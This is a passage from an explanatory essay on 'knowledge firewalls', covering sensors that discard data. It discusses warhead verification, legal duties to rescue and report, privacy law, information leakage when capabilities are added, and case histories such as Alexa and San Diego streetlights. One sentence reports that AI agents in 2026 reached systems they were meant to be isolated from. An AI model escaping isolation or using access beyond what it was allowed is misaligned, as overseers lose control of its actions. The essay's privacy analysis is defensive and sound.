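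*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), which covers a different method of comparison, promises zero knowledge only for an honest host. It also notes that every comparison depends on the reference being genuine. If the reference is fake, matching fakes will pass. If the warheads differ, the subtraction can show where, so a damaged but genuine warhead might reveal part of its design.

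### Recent trials

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that confirmed key aspects of Glaser, Barak and Goldston's protocol. However, in the final summary report of the COGNIZANT project, Marleau (2025) points out that the loaded arrays contain a secret, so the host has to keep the inspector away from them before the measurement. This makes authentication harder.

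Marleau's alternative, developed at Sandia National Laboratories, loads no secret at all. Two warheads stand on opposite sides of one detector, surrounded by a rotating mask. The openings on one side of the mask match the solid areas on the other. If the mask lets through a fraction m of the radiation from warhead A, it lets through 1 − m from warhead B, and the detector receives

mA + (1 − m)B

If A and B are equal, m cancels out and the count stays constant as the mask turns. If they differ in shape or strength, the count rises and falls. Before the measurement, the inspector can examine the detector and mask and test them with a radioactive source, choosing the source's distance and the mask's position herself. During the measurement, she sees only whether the count has crossed an upper or lower alarm level.

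The laboratory demonstration used small radioactive sources that moved in circles to imitate rings. In matching pairs, both rings had a radius of 5, 10 or 15 cm, and in mismatched pairs one ring was 2 cm larger. The results agreed with a computer model's predictions. The detector is so wide, though, that the edges of the mask cause small fluctuations even when the objects match. Marleau warns that someone might extract design information by saving data from many repeated measurements. A treaty would therefore need to limit what inspectors record and how often they repeat the measurement.

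The analog barrier that Kowitt and colleagues described in 2026 uses a uranium foil as well as a circuit to protect information. The foil, whose thickness is undisclosed, sits in the neutron beam and disguises the counts that the circuit lets through. It affects both inspected objects equally, so an inspector can compare their counts without being able to work out what either object contains. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, repeated measurements of highly enriched uranium plates agreed with one another, while depleted uranium plates, standing in for a fake warhead, gave a different result.

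The trial used plates rather than warheads and left much of the equipment unaudited. Kowitt and colleagues concede that someone could replace a component in the factory or during shipping, but they do not specify how many parts an inspector should destroy or how often to repeat the checks. They argue that the circuit is easy to inspect, but their argument does not cover the detector, its high-voltage supply or the cables. A barrier that worked correctly would still give the wrong answer if someone had tampered with the detector.

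*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to records instead of objects. Its prototype lets a state prove that its records of warhead locations comply with a treaty without revealing the records. An inspector still needs a physical measurement to find out whether the object in a container is a warhead.

Comparing objects in this way would not suit the corridor, because the natural reference would be the empty corridor. Subtracting it would hide the walls and radiators but show where the person was.

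## Whether discarding the data removes the duty to respond

An operator who hopes that a knowledge firewall will free it from a duty to help people is relying on three premises:

1. A duty to help or warn arises only when the person who owes it knows that someone is in danger.
2. A system that keeps no representation of its surroundings knows nothing about them.
3. If the system knows nothing, its operator knows nothing either.

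Some legal duties don't depend on knowledge. In the United States, a company that makes a patented product without permission infringes the patent even if it didn't know the patent existed. Duties to help are different, because nobody can respond to an emergency they don't know about. In *Harding v Price* (1948), an English court cleared a lorry driver of failing to report an accident because he hadn't noticed his trailer hitting a parked car. The premise that a duty requires knowledge is roughly right for duties to help, but the law often treats people as knowing things they were never aware of.

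Duties fall on people and companies, not on machines, so the premises about the system matter less than they seem to. A firewall can keep an operator ignorant only by stopping information before it reaches them. If an alarm reaches a ship's master and the system then erases every trace of it, she has still received it, and the deletion only makes that harder to prove. A firewall also can't stop information from other sources, such as a distress call by radio.

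### What the law counts as knowing

The US Supreme Court set out the main distinctions in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The examples below apply them to a case where someone has collapsed in a care home corridor.

| Standard | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Being aware of the fact | The night guard sees her on a monitor |
| Wilful blindness | Believing that the fact is highly probable and acting to avoid learning it | The guard hears a fall and a cry, then switches the monitor off |
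| Recklessness | Knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk | The owner knows that residents often fall there at night and has nobody check |
| Constructive knowledge | Not knowing, but having a duty to know | The owner never thinks about falls, although any careful owner would |

In the case, the French company SEB had an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design. He missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying fryers to Sunbeam, an American company. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued.

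A person who encourages someone else to infringe a patent breaks the law only if they know about the infringement. The Court held that wilful blindness was enough if the defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and took deliberate action to avoid learning of it. Indifference to a known risk does not qualify. Pentalpha met both requirements, and the Court could think of no motive for withholding the information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

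According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, this was the first time the Court had let wilful blindness substitute for actual knowledge, and the ruling could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge. But the ruling concerns American federal law, so it doesn't settle what a British shipowner or a French landlord has to know.

A firewall is obviously a deliberate action. The requirement of belief is harder to meet, because the builder makes the choice long before anyone is in danger. Suppose an uncrewed ship has a 1% chance on each voyage of passing someone in distress. On any one voyage, its operator has good reason to think that nobody is out there. But if the operator runs 300 voyages a year, the chance of passing at least one such person is

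1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Whether the operator is wilfully blind therefore depends on which fact it has to suspect. Pentalpha suspected something specific, that SEB had patented this fryer. A court that followed the case closely would probably ask whether the operator suspected that a particular person was in the water, and on that test the operator would not be wilfully blind. A court would be much more likely to find wilful blindness if the ship's cameras picked up a flare and the operator had programmed the gate to hold back flares.

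The reasons for the design would also be evidence. The corridor sensor discards its frames to protect passers-by, and its builder can point to documents that recorded this reason before anyone fell. If someone at an operator had warned by email that better cameras would oblige the company to make rescues, that email would damage its defence as badly as Pentalpha's incomplete instructions to its lawyer damaged Pentalpha's.

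Constructive knowledge is a bigger threat to the operator because it depends on what a careful operator would have found out, not on what this one believed. A firewall is therefore no defence to a complaint that the operator should have had better information. The care the law expects varies with the place. Few people would expect a sensor on an ordinary office door to detect that someone has collapsed, and an owner who fits one that can't is arguably in the same position as an owner who fits none. A care home may have to do more. A visible sensor can also make people think that someone is watching over them, so the owner should put up a notice saying that nobody is.

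### People "found" at sea

Maritime law is the hardest test for the argument, because it imposes an unusually strong duty to help strangers. Article 98(1) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges each state to require the masters of ships flying its flag to assist anyone "found at sea in danger of being lost". Masters must also go to the rescue of people in distress as fast as possible, "if informed of their need of assistance", in so far as this can reasonably be expected of them. Neither duty applies if helping would seriously endanger the ship, its crew or its passengers. For an uncrewed ship, only danger to the ship itself would count.

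The word "informed" in Article 98 best supports a plea of ignorance. A master hasn't been informed if nobody has called her and her ship has sent her no signal. "Found" is less helpful to the operator, because a ship that detects a lifeboat well enough to steer around it has arguably found the people inside, even if its software labels them an obstacle. Halog, in *(No) Help in Sight*, considers people to be in danger of being lost if an experienced sailor would have reasonable grounds to fear for their lives. This objective standard is close to constructive knowledge, but it applies to the danger, not to whether they have been found. Article 98 leaves open whether detection by a machine counts as finding someone.

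The international collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper look-out by sight, by hearing and by all available means that suit the conditions. A firewall that discarded everything the ship sensed would break this rule. One that passed on only the position and movement of obstacles might not, because the rule exists mainly to prevent collisions. That is open to dispute, however, because the rule also requires a "full appraisal of the situation".

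### Whether the duty requires preparation

Halog argues that nobody can escape the duty to rescue by building a ship that cannot rescue anyone. He treats Article 98 as a duty of due diligence, which means that flag states must take all necessary and appropriate measures. How much help a ship can give depends on preparation, such as stocking food and medicine, maintaining rescue equipment and training staff. If nobody had to prepare, rescue would generally be impossible and the article would achieve nothing. Because states must interpret treaties in good faith, Halog concludes that a duty to rescue includes a duty to be capable of rescue.

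His examples are about rescue equipment and training. The reasoning extends fairly naturally to sensors, since a rescue ladder is useless if nothing on the ship can detect people who need it, but this extension is weaker than the original argument. "If informed" suggests that the drafters accepted that some ships would never hear of an emergency, and a duty to be ready for people in distress doesn't imply a duty to search for them. It is easier to defend a middle position, in which the operator doesn't have to add sensors to look for people in distress but may not discard signs of distress that its navigation sensors already pick up.

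Other legal writers, whom Halog cites, think the law should expect less of uncrewed ships. They argue that the duty is limited to what can "reasonably be expected", and that this excludes a rescue by a ship with nobody aboard to lift people out of the water or look after them. Halog answers that this inability is a design choice, because engineers could give the ship a way for people to climb aboard, a shelter with food and water, and basic medical supplies, although nobody would be there to give treatment. He thinks the real obstacle is cost, which he does not accept as a reason to weaken a duty to save lives.

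Even if Halog's opponents are right about rescue, their argument does little to justify a firewall. The limit they rely on applies to going to the rescue, not to assisting people the ship has already found. Halog interprets "assistance" broadly, as any contribution to a rescue. A ship that can't take anyone aboard could still report their position and wait nearby, but only if it notices them. One can therefore accept that uncrewed ships need not pick people up and still object to a ship that discards what it sees of them.

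In 2024, the International Maritime Rescue Federation (IMRF) took a position close to Halog's. A working group at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had just left open whether to require only limited assistance from autonomous ships. IMRF pointed out that remote waters have few dedicated rescue vessels or aircraft, so rescue services ask the nearest ship to help. If that ship has no means of helping, the next one may be many hours away.

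### The IMO code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, IMO adopted the MASS Code, a safety code for cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions. The text is in an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026). Its provisions on rescue mostly favour Halog. Each ship should have a plan that enables its master to help people in distress when she has a duty to. Rescue equipment on board should work safely without a crew. People taken aboard should have somewhere safe to stay and a way to talk to the remote control centre. The master may be on shore, but she remains responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times.

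The code has gaps, though. Its rule on rescue equipment covers equipment "provided on board" and doesn't itself require any. A flag state can also agree to waive the whole chapter on search and rescue, depending on how the ship will operate. A waiver would not cancel the duty to assist, because the code only supplements the Law of the Sea Convention and SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea.

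A knowledge firewall would be harder to reconcile with the chapters on navigation and data. Under these chapters, the navigation system should continuously monitor all the information needed for safe navigation, predict what will happen next, and make the information and its analysis available when needed. Because the requirement is meant to support navigation, an operator could still claim that a lifeboat is only an obstacle to avoid.

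The requirement to keep records is less flexible. The ship should store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct all its operations and automated decisions, and make the data available to investigators on request. The corridor device normally keeps data for only ten seconds. A ship with a firewall might comply by logging its gate messages and decisions instead of its camera images, if the flag state accepted this as complete. The log could then show that the ship had changed course to avoid something without telling anyone what it was.

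The code is voluntary for now. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), it applies from 1 July 2026, and IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. The main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records that several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. Until a mandatory version is in force, an operator's binding duties come from older conventions and national laws, whose drafters assumed that a ship would have people on board.

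### Driverless cars and the Molly problem

Article 31 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic gives drivers a similar duty. A driver involved in an accident must stop and, if someone is hurt, notify the police. A driverless car has nobody inside to do either. A later amendment lets an approved automated system satisfy the convention's rule that every moving vehicle must have a driver, but it does not assign the driver's duties after a collision to anyone else.

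The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, discusses this as the "Molly problem" in its report *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021). An unoccupied self-driving car hits a young girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, and there are no witnesses. The question is what should happen next and what the car should have recorded. The Autonomous Driving Alliance and the Technical University of Munich devised the problem as a counterpoint to the better-known puzzles about whom a car should hit.

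ITU summarises a survey by Krügel, Uhl and Balcombe about cars stopping, calling the police and recording the scene after a collision. The great majority of participants thought self-driving cars would and should do these things. They judged an accident morally worse if the car lacked these abilities, even when this made no difference to the victim. They said they would pay for the equipment, though their willingness to pay was well below their stated preference for such cars. The researchers suggest that regulation may be needed because the market alone might not supply the equipment.

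A survey is evidence of what the public expects. This matters in Europe because whether a product is defective under product liability law there depends partly on the safety people are entitled to expect. But a survey can't create a legal duty, and respondents often overstate what they would pay.

A car with a firewall can still stop and call for help after a collision. To do both, its controls need only a single signal that the car has hit something and a rule to stay put afterwards. The Cruise car lacked such a rule. Recording the scene is harder because a strict firewall forbids it. One compromise is a sealed recorder that overwrites its data every 30 seconds, stops overwriting after a collision and cannot influence the controls.

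The compromise fails if the car doesn't notice the collision. Hitting a small child may jolt a heavy car no more than a pothole does, and if the car drives on, it will overwrite the evidence within 30 seconds. Because of this kind of failure, the survey concludes that if people's preferences count, a car choosing between two manoeuvres should be less willing to choose the one that might leave it unaware that it had hit someone.

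### Rules to delete and rules to keep

Privacy law will rarely be the only reason an operator has no records after an accident, even if the operator says the law required it to delete them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and limits how long an organisation may keep it. If another EU or national law requires a log, complying with that law is a valid purpose. The regulation still limits what goes into the log, so if braking data and gate messages are enough to explain an accident, the operator should not keep faces as well. The EU already combines limits on data with logging by requiring both a distraction warning and an event data recorder in new cars.

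Article 11 of the regulation does excuse deliberate ignorance. An organisation that has no need to know who people are doesn't have to find out merely to comply with the regulation. If someone asks the corridor's owner for a copy of her data, the owner can reply that it has no way to tell which data is hers. The excuse covers only duties under data protection law, so it wouldn't help the owner against a claim from someone the door had injured.

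Other EU laws encourage keeping more data. The AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must keep those logs for at least six months. These requirements do not apply yet, and a presence sensor on an office door probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

Missing records could cost manufacturers money under the EU's 2024 product liability directive. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by a defective product even if they were careful. Not knowing about the defect is a defence only if the science of the time could not have revealed it.

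A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. This rule does not seem to cover data that a firewall discarded, because that data is no longer at anyone's disposal. But the court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. According to the directive's preamble, this includes a product that lacks legally required logging. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption, but it will struggle to do so without a record of what its product did.

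The directive does not cover people whom a product only failed to rescue. It may cover someone caught in a closing door, but it does not cover a drowning swimmer whom a ship sails past, because the ship did not put her in danger.

### Whether it is wrong to choose not to know

The moral case for deliberate ignorance begins with protecting the people a sensor would otherwise watch. Someone who walks past a camera has to trust everyone who might get the footage, including the owner's future employees. Promising to look only for emergencies doesn't solve this, because a system has to watch everyone to find someone who has collapsed. Ignorance can also make people fairer, as when examiners mark papers without seeing the names. At sea, a camera that reports a crowded boat to rescuers could also report it to border police, and the people aboard may want the rescuers but not the police.

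However, a person in trouble still needs help when a system discards the data that would reveal the emergency. A builder who decides what a sensor will discard also decides which emergencies it will miss, and unlike a bystander who panics, she has months to think about it. In *Global-Tech*, the majority repeated the traditional view that people who deliberately avoid learning a fact are as culpable as people who know it. Self-interest won't correct the problem either. Halog says the duty to rescue at sea rests on reciprocity and humanity, but an uncrewed ship has no crew who might one day need rescuing, so its owner gains little from reciprocity.

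A defender of the firewall can reply that a plain door with no sensor would be just as unhelpful, and nobody blames its owner. This reply is good for the corridor but weak for an uncrewed ship that replaces a crewed one, because the crew might have seen someone in the water.

Justice Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, said it was not obvious that a lawyer who avoids finding out that a client is lying in court is as culpable as one who knowingly helps the client lie. He suggested that the answer might depend on the person's reasons for staying ignorant, or only on whether the person's conduct was justified.

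One way to test an operator's reasons for discarding the data is to work out the smallest message that would let someone respond, then see whether the operator would accept sending it. For a ship, that might be "possible people in distress" and a position, sent to the master. In mid-ocean this puts hardly anyone under surveillance, and most of the people it exposes want to be seen. Refugees who fear being sent back are an exception, but their risk justifies restricting who receives the message rather than withholding it altogether. If the operator still refuses, it is probably protecting its schedule rather than anyone's privacy.

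The answer is less clear in the corridor. Suppose the sensing side could raise an alarm, at most once a day, when someone has lain still for two minutes. The alarm could come in any of the day's 17,280 five-second intervals or not at all, so it would leak at most log₂ 17,281, or about 14 bits a day, far fewer than the presence bits. The larger drawback is that the device would have to retain information about a person for two minutes instead of ten seconds, and its processor could no longer lose everything at each reset.

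With only 64 pixels, the sensor might also raise the alarm for someone sitting on the floor with a phone. The owner of an office where colleagues walk past every few minutes can reasonably decide that the alarm isn't worth having, but that decision would be hard to defend in a care home at night, where a resident who falls may lie there until morning.

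## What happens when capabilities are added one at a time

An office owner who turns down a fall alarm will get other requests, most of them reasonable. Suppose the owner approves four over a few years: a maintenance log, a second sensor at the far end of the corridor, a learned opening schedule, and an assistant that can read staff calendars. None of them alters the first sensor or its gate, and the second sensor has an identical gate. But together, the additions let someone find out when a named employee goes home.

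| After adding | Most bits a day through the gates | How long data stays on the acting side | What someone can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17,280 | 10 seconds | Whether someone is at the door now |
| Maintenance log | 17,280 | 90 days | When people use the door |
| Second sensor | 34,560 | 90 days | Which way they walk, and roughly how fast |
| Learned schedule | 34,560 | Until someone resets it | Their routine |
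| Assistant with calendars | 34,560 | Until someone resets it, or longer if the assistant keeps notes | Who they are |

### Four reasonable requests

The first addition is a log, because motors wear out and a technician wants to know how heavily the door has been used. An engineer has the controller record the time of every movement and keep the entries for 90 days. Anyone who reads the entries can see when the first person arrives and the last one leaves.

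The log already breaks the specification, which allows the controller to keep a bit for only a few seconds. A careful reviewer would refuse the request to add it. But because the log appears to hold facts about a motor rather than people, the request may never reach anyone who has read the specification.

The second sensor switches on the lights at the far end of the corridor, and the log now records the lights as well as the door. The order of the entries shows which way someone was going. A person walking at a normal pace is in the far sensor's view for about 2.5 seconds, so roughly half of all walkers pass between two messages and are not recorded there. Anyone reading the log can work out how long the rest took to walk between the sensors. Suppose the two gates send at the same moments and the edges of the two sensors' views are 20 metres apart. Someone hurrying to the door at 2 metres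 a second appears there 10 seconds after the far sensor reports her, and someone strolling at 1 metre a second appears after 20.

Repeated walks reveal smaller differences. The log always records 15 seconds for a person who walks at a constant 1.4 metres a second, but it records 20 seconds about one time in seven for a person who walks at 1.3. Real people vary their pace, so telling two colleagues apart this way would take many walks.

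Staff then complain about waiting up to five seconds in front of a closed door. The owner has the controller learn from the log when people usually come, so it can open the door in advance. The controller divides the week into 2,016 five-minute slots and stores a figure for each. By the data processing inequality, this schedule contains no more information about people than the log did, but it is much easier to read. Deleting old log entries also no longer removes what the controller learned from them. Anyone watching the door can learn the routine too. If one employee leaves at 18:40 every weekday, the door still opens at 18:40 even in the week she is on holiday.

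Finally, the owner installs an AI assistant that reads staff calendars to book meeting rooms. It can also read the door log, because people ask it why the door is stuck. Suppose 40 people work on the floor and one employee often stays late. On any evening, the calendars show that some of the others were travelling, on leave or in a meeting elsewhere. If each late evening rules out half of the remaining colleagues, an average of fewer than one will remain after six evenings. The assistant can then tell anyone who asks when that employee usually goes home.

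The owner might instruct the assistant not to combine the two sources, or might deny it access to one of them. These measures help, but in 2026 AI agents reached systems their developers had meant to isolate them from.

### Why a limit on bits does not limit harm

Let X be who was where, Z the messages from the gates, and C everything else available to the acting side, including the calendars. The most that the messages can add to what C already reveals is:

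I(X; Z | C) ≤ H(Z) ≤ 34,560 bits a day

This holds for any C and any software, however capable, so the builder's original calculation for one gate remains correct, and its result doubles when the builder adds the second.

Harm has no such limit. A stalker learns almost nothing from a 1 from the gate if any of 40 people could be at the door at 18:40, but if the calendars place 39 of them elsewhere, he can use the same 1 to locate a particular woman. Messages the controller stored can also become more revealing long afterwards, when someone obtains an old calendar or a better model to analyse them with.

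In *Non-Invasive User Tracking via Passive Sensing*, Wang and Tague tested this kind of inference on counts of the people in each room of an office building. A count alone doesn't identify anyone, but if two people are in a meeting room, one leaves, and the count in a private office rises from zero to one, the person who moved is probably the owner of that office.

Their software treated each person's day as a chain of moves between rooms, with probabilities learned from earlier days, and searched for the set of movements that best explained the counts. The real data covered four people and 14 rooms over ten days. The software placed people in the right room 96% of the time with a count every second, but less than 20% of the time with a count every 128 seconds. In a simulation with 20 people and a count every second, accuracy was about 61%.

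The conditions favoured the attack, because the counts were perfect, the software had learned from records of where these same people had been, and counts for every room reveal more than two presence bits do. The software had no calendars, though. The drop in accuracy at longer intervals is the most useful result for a builder, because it suggests that a slow gate protects people's identities as well as reducing the number of bits.

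### When two sound parts leak together

The four changes reveal a great deal without sending anything around the gates. Connecting components can also create a leak that bypasses the gates, even if each component passed its own audit. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts how Daryl McCullough showed that noninterference doesn't compose, so two systems can each satisfy it while the system formed by connecting them violates it.

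A pair of imaginary sensing units shows how this can happen. Each unit handles protected messages that the acting side can't see. Once a day, to signal that it is working, each unit sends the acting side a single bit that shows whether it handled an odd or even number of these messages. To keep that bit from revealing anything, each unit tosses a coin every day and sends one extra protected message if the coin lands heads. When a unit is tested alone, its bit is as random as the coin, whatever its sensor detects.

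Now an engineer connects the units so that each one's extra message goes to the other. Let n be the number of visitors the first unit reports, with one protected message for each, and let d₁ and d₂ be 1 if the first and second units send their extra messages and 0 if they don't. Both units count both extra messages, so their bits are:

a = n + d₁ + d₂ (mod 2)

b = d₁ + d₂ (mod 2)

Each bit is still random, but subtracting one from the other cancels both coins and leaves n (mod 2). The acting side can therefore compute whether the number of visitors was odd. If only one person could have come that night, the result reveals whether she did.

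The leak depends on messages going in both directions. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that joining systems preserves noninterference as long as there is no feedback, and gave a way to join systems with feedback that also preserves it. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, worked out which of several related properties each kind of connection preserves.

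| Property | What it requires | Side by side | One feeds the other | Each feeds the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised noninterference | Whatever the protected inputs, the same visible behaviour remains possible | Survives | Survives | Depends on the systems |
| Noninference | Removing all protected activity leaves visible behaviour that is still possible | Survives | Survives | Survives |
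| Separability | Any protected activity can occur with any visible behaviour | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Noninference still holds however systems that satisfy it are connected, but it is a weak guarantee because it allows added protected input to influence what an observer sees. Separability is much stronger, but its drawback is that it blocks influence in both directions. In McLean's example, the protected side can't record the other side's events in an audit file and send that file out on a protected channel. In the corridor, separability would prevent the sensing side from using the door's position to discount the warm air that comes in when the door opens.

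McCullough's own replacement, restrictiveness, limits what a user can infer about protected information. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes it as composable, so any collection of restrictive systems forms a restrictive whole. McLean considers separability simpler. Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993), in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, object that composable properties may be too strict for each component, since they have to hold for every possible connection. Shi and colleagues propose taking the actual connections into account, which takes less work but means checking again when someone changes a connection.

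The corridor's one-way link prevents feedback through the wiring, but warm air from the open door still reaches the heat array. The learned schedule makes this worse, because messages from weeks ago now help determine when the door opens.

A program's silence can also leak a secret. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld studied a version of noninterference that lets a secret determine whether a program gets stuck. Practical tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce this version because it makes loops easier to handle. But it can fail when two programs run together and each regularly gets a turn. For example, one program might send "still waiting" until it receives a message from the other, which makes the other's silence visible. A stricter version, which also forbids secrets from affecting progress, still holds when the programs are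 combined.

### How a correct device can leak

A specification usually leaves some choices to the engineer, and refinement is the process of making them. Ordinary refinement guarantees that the finished device does only what the specification allows, but the device may still reveal information that the specification kept secret. *Checking and Automating Confidentiality Theory in Isabelle/UTP* (2023) credits Jeremy Jacob with drawing attention to this "refinement paradox".

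Suppose the corridor's specification lets the gate send each message at any moment within a tenth of a second of the five-second mark. If the gate might send at any of those moments, whoever is there, the timing reveals nothing. But a supplier could build a gate that sends early for tall people and late for short ones. Its messages all fall within the permitted range, so it meets the specification, but anyone with a good clock can tell tall people from short ones.

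McLean explains that removing possible outputs can make a channel carry information when it carried none before. The leaky gate's timing is informative because the gate can do less than the specification allows.

*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives an example in which programs exchange messages. The specification never lets a sender infer whether the receiver's queue is full. Two implementations pass the standard refinement check, but one gives the sender information about the receiver.

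One remedy is to leave no open choices that the acting side could observe. Real clocks would still need a small tolerance, which the builder would have to count as possible leakage. Another remedy is a stricter form of refinement. *Checking and Automating Confidentiality Theory in Isabelle/UTP* lists proposals by Jan Jürjens, Carroll Morgan and Michael Banks, and automates the checks for Banks's.

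Stricter methods can also save work when a design changes. *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017) proves that if an abstract design satisfies certain step-by-step security conditions, a refinement of it needs new proof only for the state variables it adds. If it adds no state variables and no events, security carries over without new proof. This result applies to formal models of operating-system kernels, but it suggests checking whether a proposed change to a firewall adds a place to hold information or a new kind of event, both of which the maintenance log adds.

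### Voice recordings and streetlights

Two real products lost their restrictions in different ways, and their histories illustrate the reasons operators give for using more of what a sensor can provide. Neither product was a knowledge firewall, since both could capture and send far more than a presence bit.

Some of Amazon's Echo speakers had an option called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which processed speech on the device so that the audio didn't go to Amazon's cloud. Amazon withdrew it on 28 March 2025. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reports that the company told customers it was expanding Alexa with generative AI features that rely on the cloud's processing power. Newsday reported that the option had worked on only three models, and only for US customers who used English. Amazon said fewer than 0.03% of its customers used it.

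The option had never kept all speech at home. In *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, mjtsai notes that Alexa still sent audio for calls and messages, training it to recognise a voice, and a home-security feature.

Amazon moved the affected customers to the "Don't save recordings" setting. This replaced a limit on where the audio goes (a partial version of no reach) with a promise about how long Amazon keeps it (a version of no persistence that customers can't check). The Conversation (2025) reported that choosing not to save recordings would also disable personalisation.

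San Diego began installing "smart" streetlights around 2016, as part of a roughly $30 million programme that also fitted energy-saving bulbs. The streetlights had cameras and microphones, and the city wanted data on traffic and parking. Voice of San Diego found that the project's papers had listed "Surveillance" and "Gun Shot Detection" among its services from the start. Council member Chris Cate remembered city staff assuring him that the police couldn't get the raw video because another company held it.

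In August 2018, detectives investigating a fatal shooting noticed a camera in a nearby streetlight. The Los Angeles Times' *As San Diego increases use of streetlamp cameras, ACLU raises surveillance concerns* (2019) reports that this was the first time the police had used footage from one. A year later, they had viewed footage in more than 140 investigations and said it was crucial in about 40% of them. The first case is a good argument for the cameras. The police had arrested a man for murder, but the video showed that the victim had attacked him first, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

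In 2019, the police said they erased the cameras' footage after five days unless they needed it for a case, and department policy limited its use to violent crimes. But that policy was internal and open to change, and the mayor's office was still developing a citywide policy.

San Diego also provides the closest thing to a restriction that held. In September 2020, the mayor ordered the sensors and cameras off until the city had a law to govern them, according to Cities Today. The city adopted that law in 2022. On 1 August 2023, after a shutdown of nearly three years, the council let the police use cameras and number-plate readers on 500 streetlights, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023).

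The new rules are public and more detailed, but they let police keep video for longer. The limit is now 15 days instead of five, and 30 days for number-plate data, according to SDtoday's *City of San Diego approves the installation of 500 Smart Streetlights*. The intended uses have also changed. In 2019, city officials hoped to use the streetlights to track parking-meter violations. San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy Smart Streetlight Camera* (2025) forbids using them to investigate parking violations, and another version of the policy gives investigating violent crime as a primary purpose.

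These cases can't show how often restrictions fail, because sensors still used only for their original purpose rarely make the news. But pressure on restrictions can come from different sources. Amazon wanted to build a more capable product, whereas San Diego's police found a valuable use for data that already existed.

### A budget for leakage

A leakage budget is a written limit on how much sensor-dependent information a machine may pass and store, and every change has to fit within it. The budget should cover the whole building, because devices on 500 doors can each stay within their own limits and together pass up to 8.64 million bits a day, enough to follow people from door to door.

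The budget gives people a reason to ask for less. The technician in the corridor needs to know how many times the door has moved, not when. At 200 openings a day, a 90-day log contains 18,000 opening times and takes up about 250,000 bits. A counter that goes up to 65,535 takes 16 bits and gives the technician the total. The counter should be mechanical and sit inside the locked case, because software that could read it every second could recreate the log.

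When a system needs more than a total, the builder can distort the data before anyone stores it. In *Privacy-Enhanced Architecture for Occupancy-based HVAC Control*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2016) designed a way to do this for heating and ventilation. They choose the probability of reporting each false count to minimise the mutual information between a person's movements and the reported counts, while keeping the loss of heating performance within a set limit. Heating can tolerate false counts because a room that gets air for six people instead of five is hardly less comfortable, but a false value in the bit that stops a door from closing could let it close on someone.

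Distortion also fails if a dishonest sensing side can learn the noise in advance. *Formal approaches to information hiding* describes a case, from Wittbold and Johnson, in which an observer sees only x XOR y, a bit that is 1 when x and y differ. If x is random and hidden, the observer can't work out y. But a processor that knows x before choosing y can control the result and so send its own message. The gate should therefore generate the noise itself and never reveal it to the processor.

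A budget in bits doesn't limit harm, so the owner needs to test for harm directly. Before approving a change, she can give a tester everything the acting side would have, along with the calendars, a staff directory and the best model available, and ask him to name volunteers who have used the corridor. If he does much better than guessing, the change fails. Jia and colleagues recommend assuming an adversary who already has a lot of other information, because weaker adversaries can do no better. The owner should repeat the test every year or so, even if nothing in the building has changed, because the models will have improved.

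### What should trigger a new audit

Most of the changes in the corridor would look like routine maintenance, so the owner should list in advance what counts as a change to the firewall. A new audit is due when:

- a component starts storing anything that depends on a gate's messages
- someone adds a sensor or a gate anywhere in the building
- a person or program gets access to existing data for the first time
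- the acting side gains other information about the same people
- a more capable model replaces the one that analyses the data
- the acting side gains control of something the sensors can detect, such as the lights
- the building gets a new owner, or the owner finds a new purpose for the data

The log and the schedule would both trigger an audit because they store something new. The second sensor would trigger one because it adds a gate, and the assistant would trigger one for two or three reasons. The auditor can then repeat the paired runs and memory searches on the whole system, not just the new part.

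Reviews can take months. California Insider's *San Diego Police Say ‘Smart Streetlights’ Have Helped Solve Hundreds of Crimes* reports that the police asked in May to move some cameras and expected to wait until November for a full council hearing. The request first needed a community meeting, a three-month review by a privacy board and a committee presentation. That wait may be reasonable for a police camera, but a building manager who had to wait six months to replace a light switch would probably stop reporting changes. Small changes that store nothing, sense nothing and give nobody new access should go through without a review.

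Hardware can enforce part of the budget when the review fails, because no software update can remove its limits. The door controller has no network port, so the assistant can't read anything from it until someone opens the case and fits one. If the controller also has only 64 bytes of writable memory, it can hold fewer than 40 opening times and has no room for a schedule with 2,016 entries. If the door and the lights have separate, unconnected controllers, neither controller can compare the two sensors.

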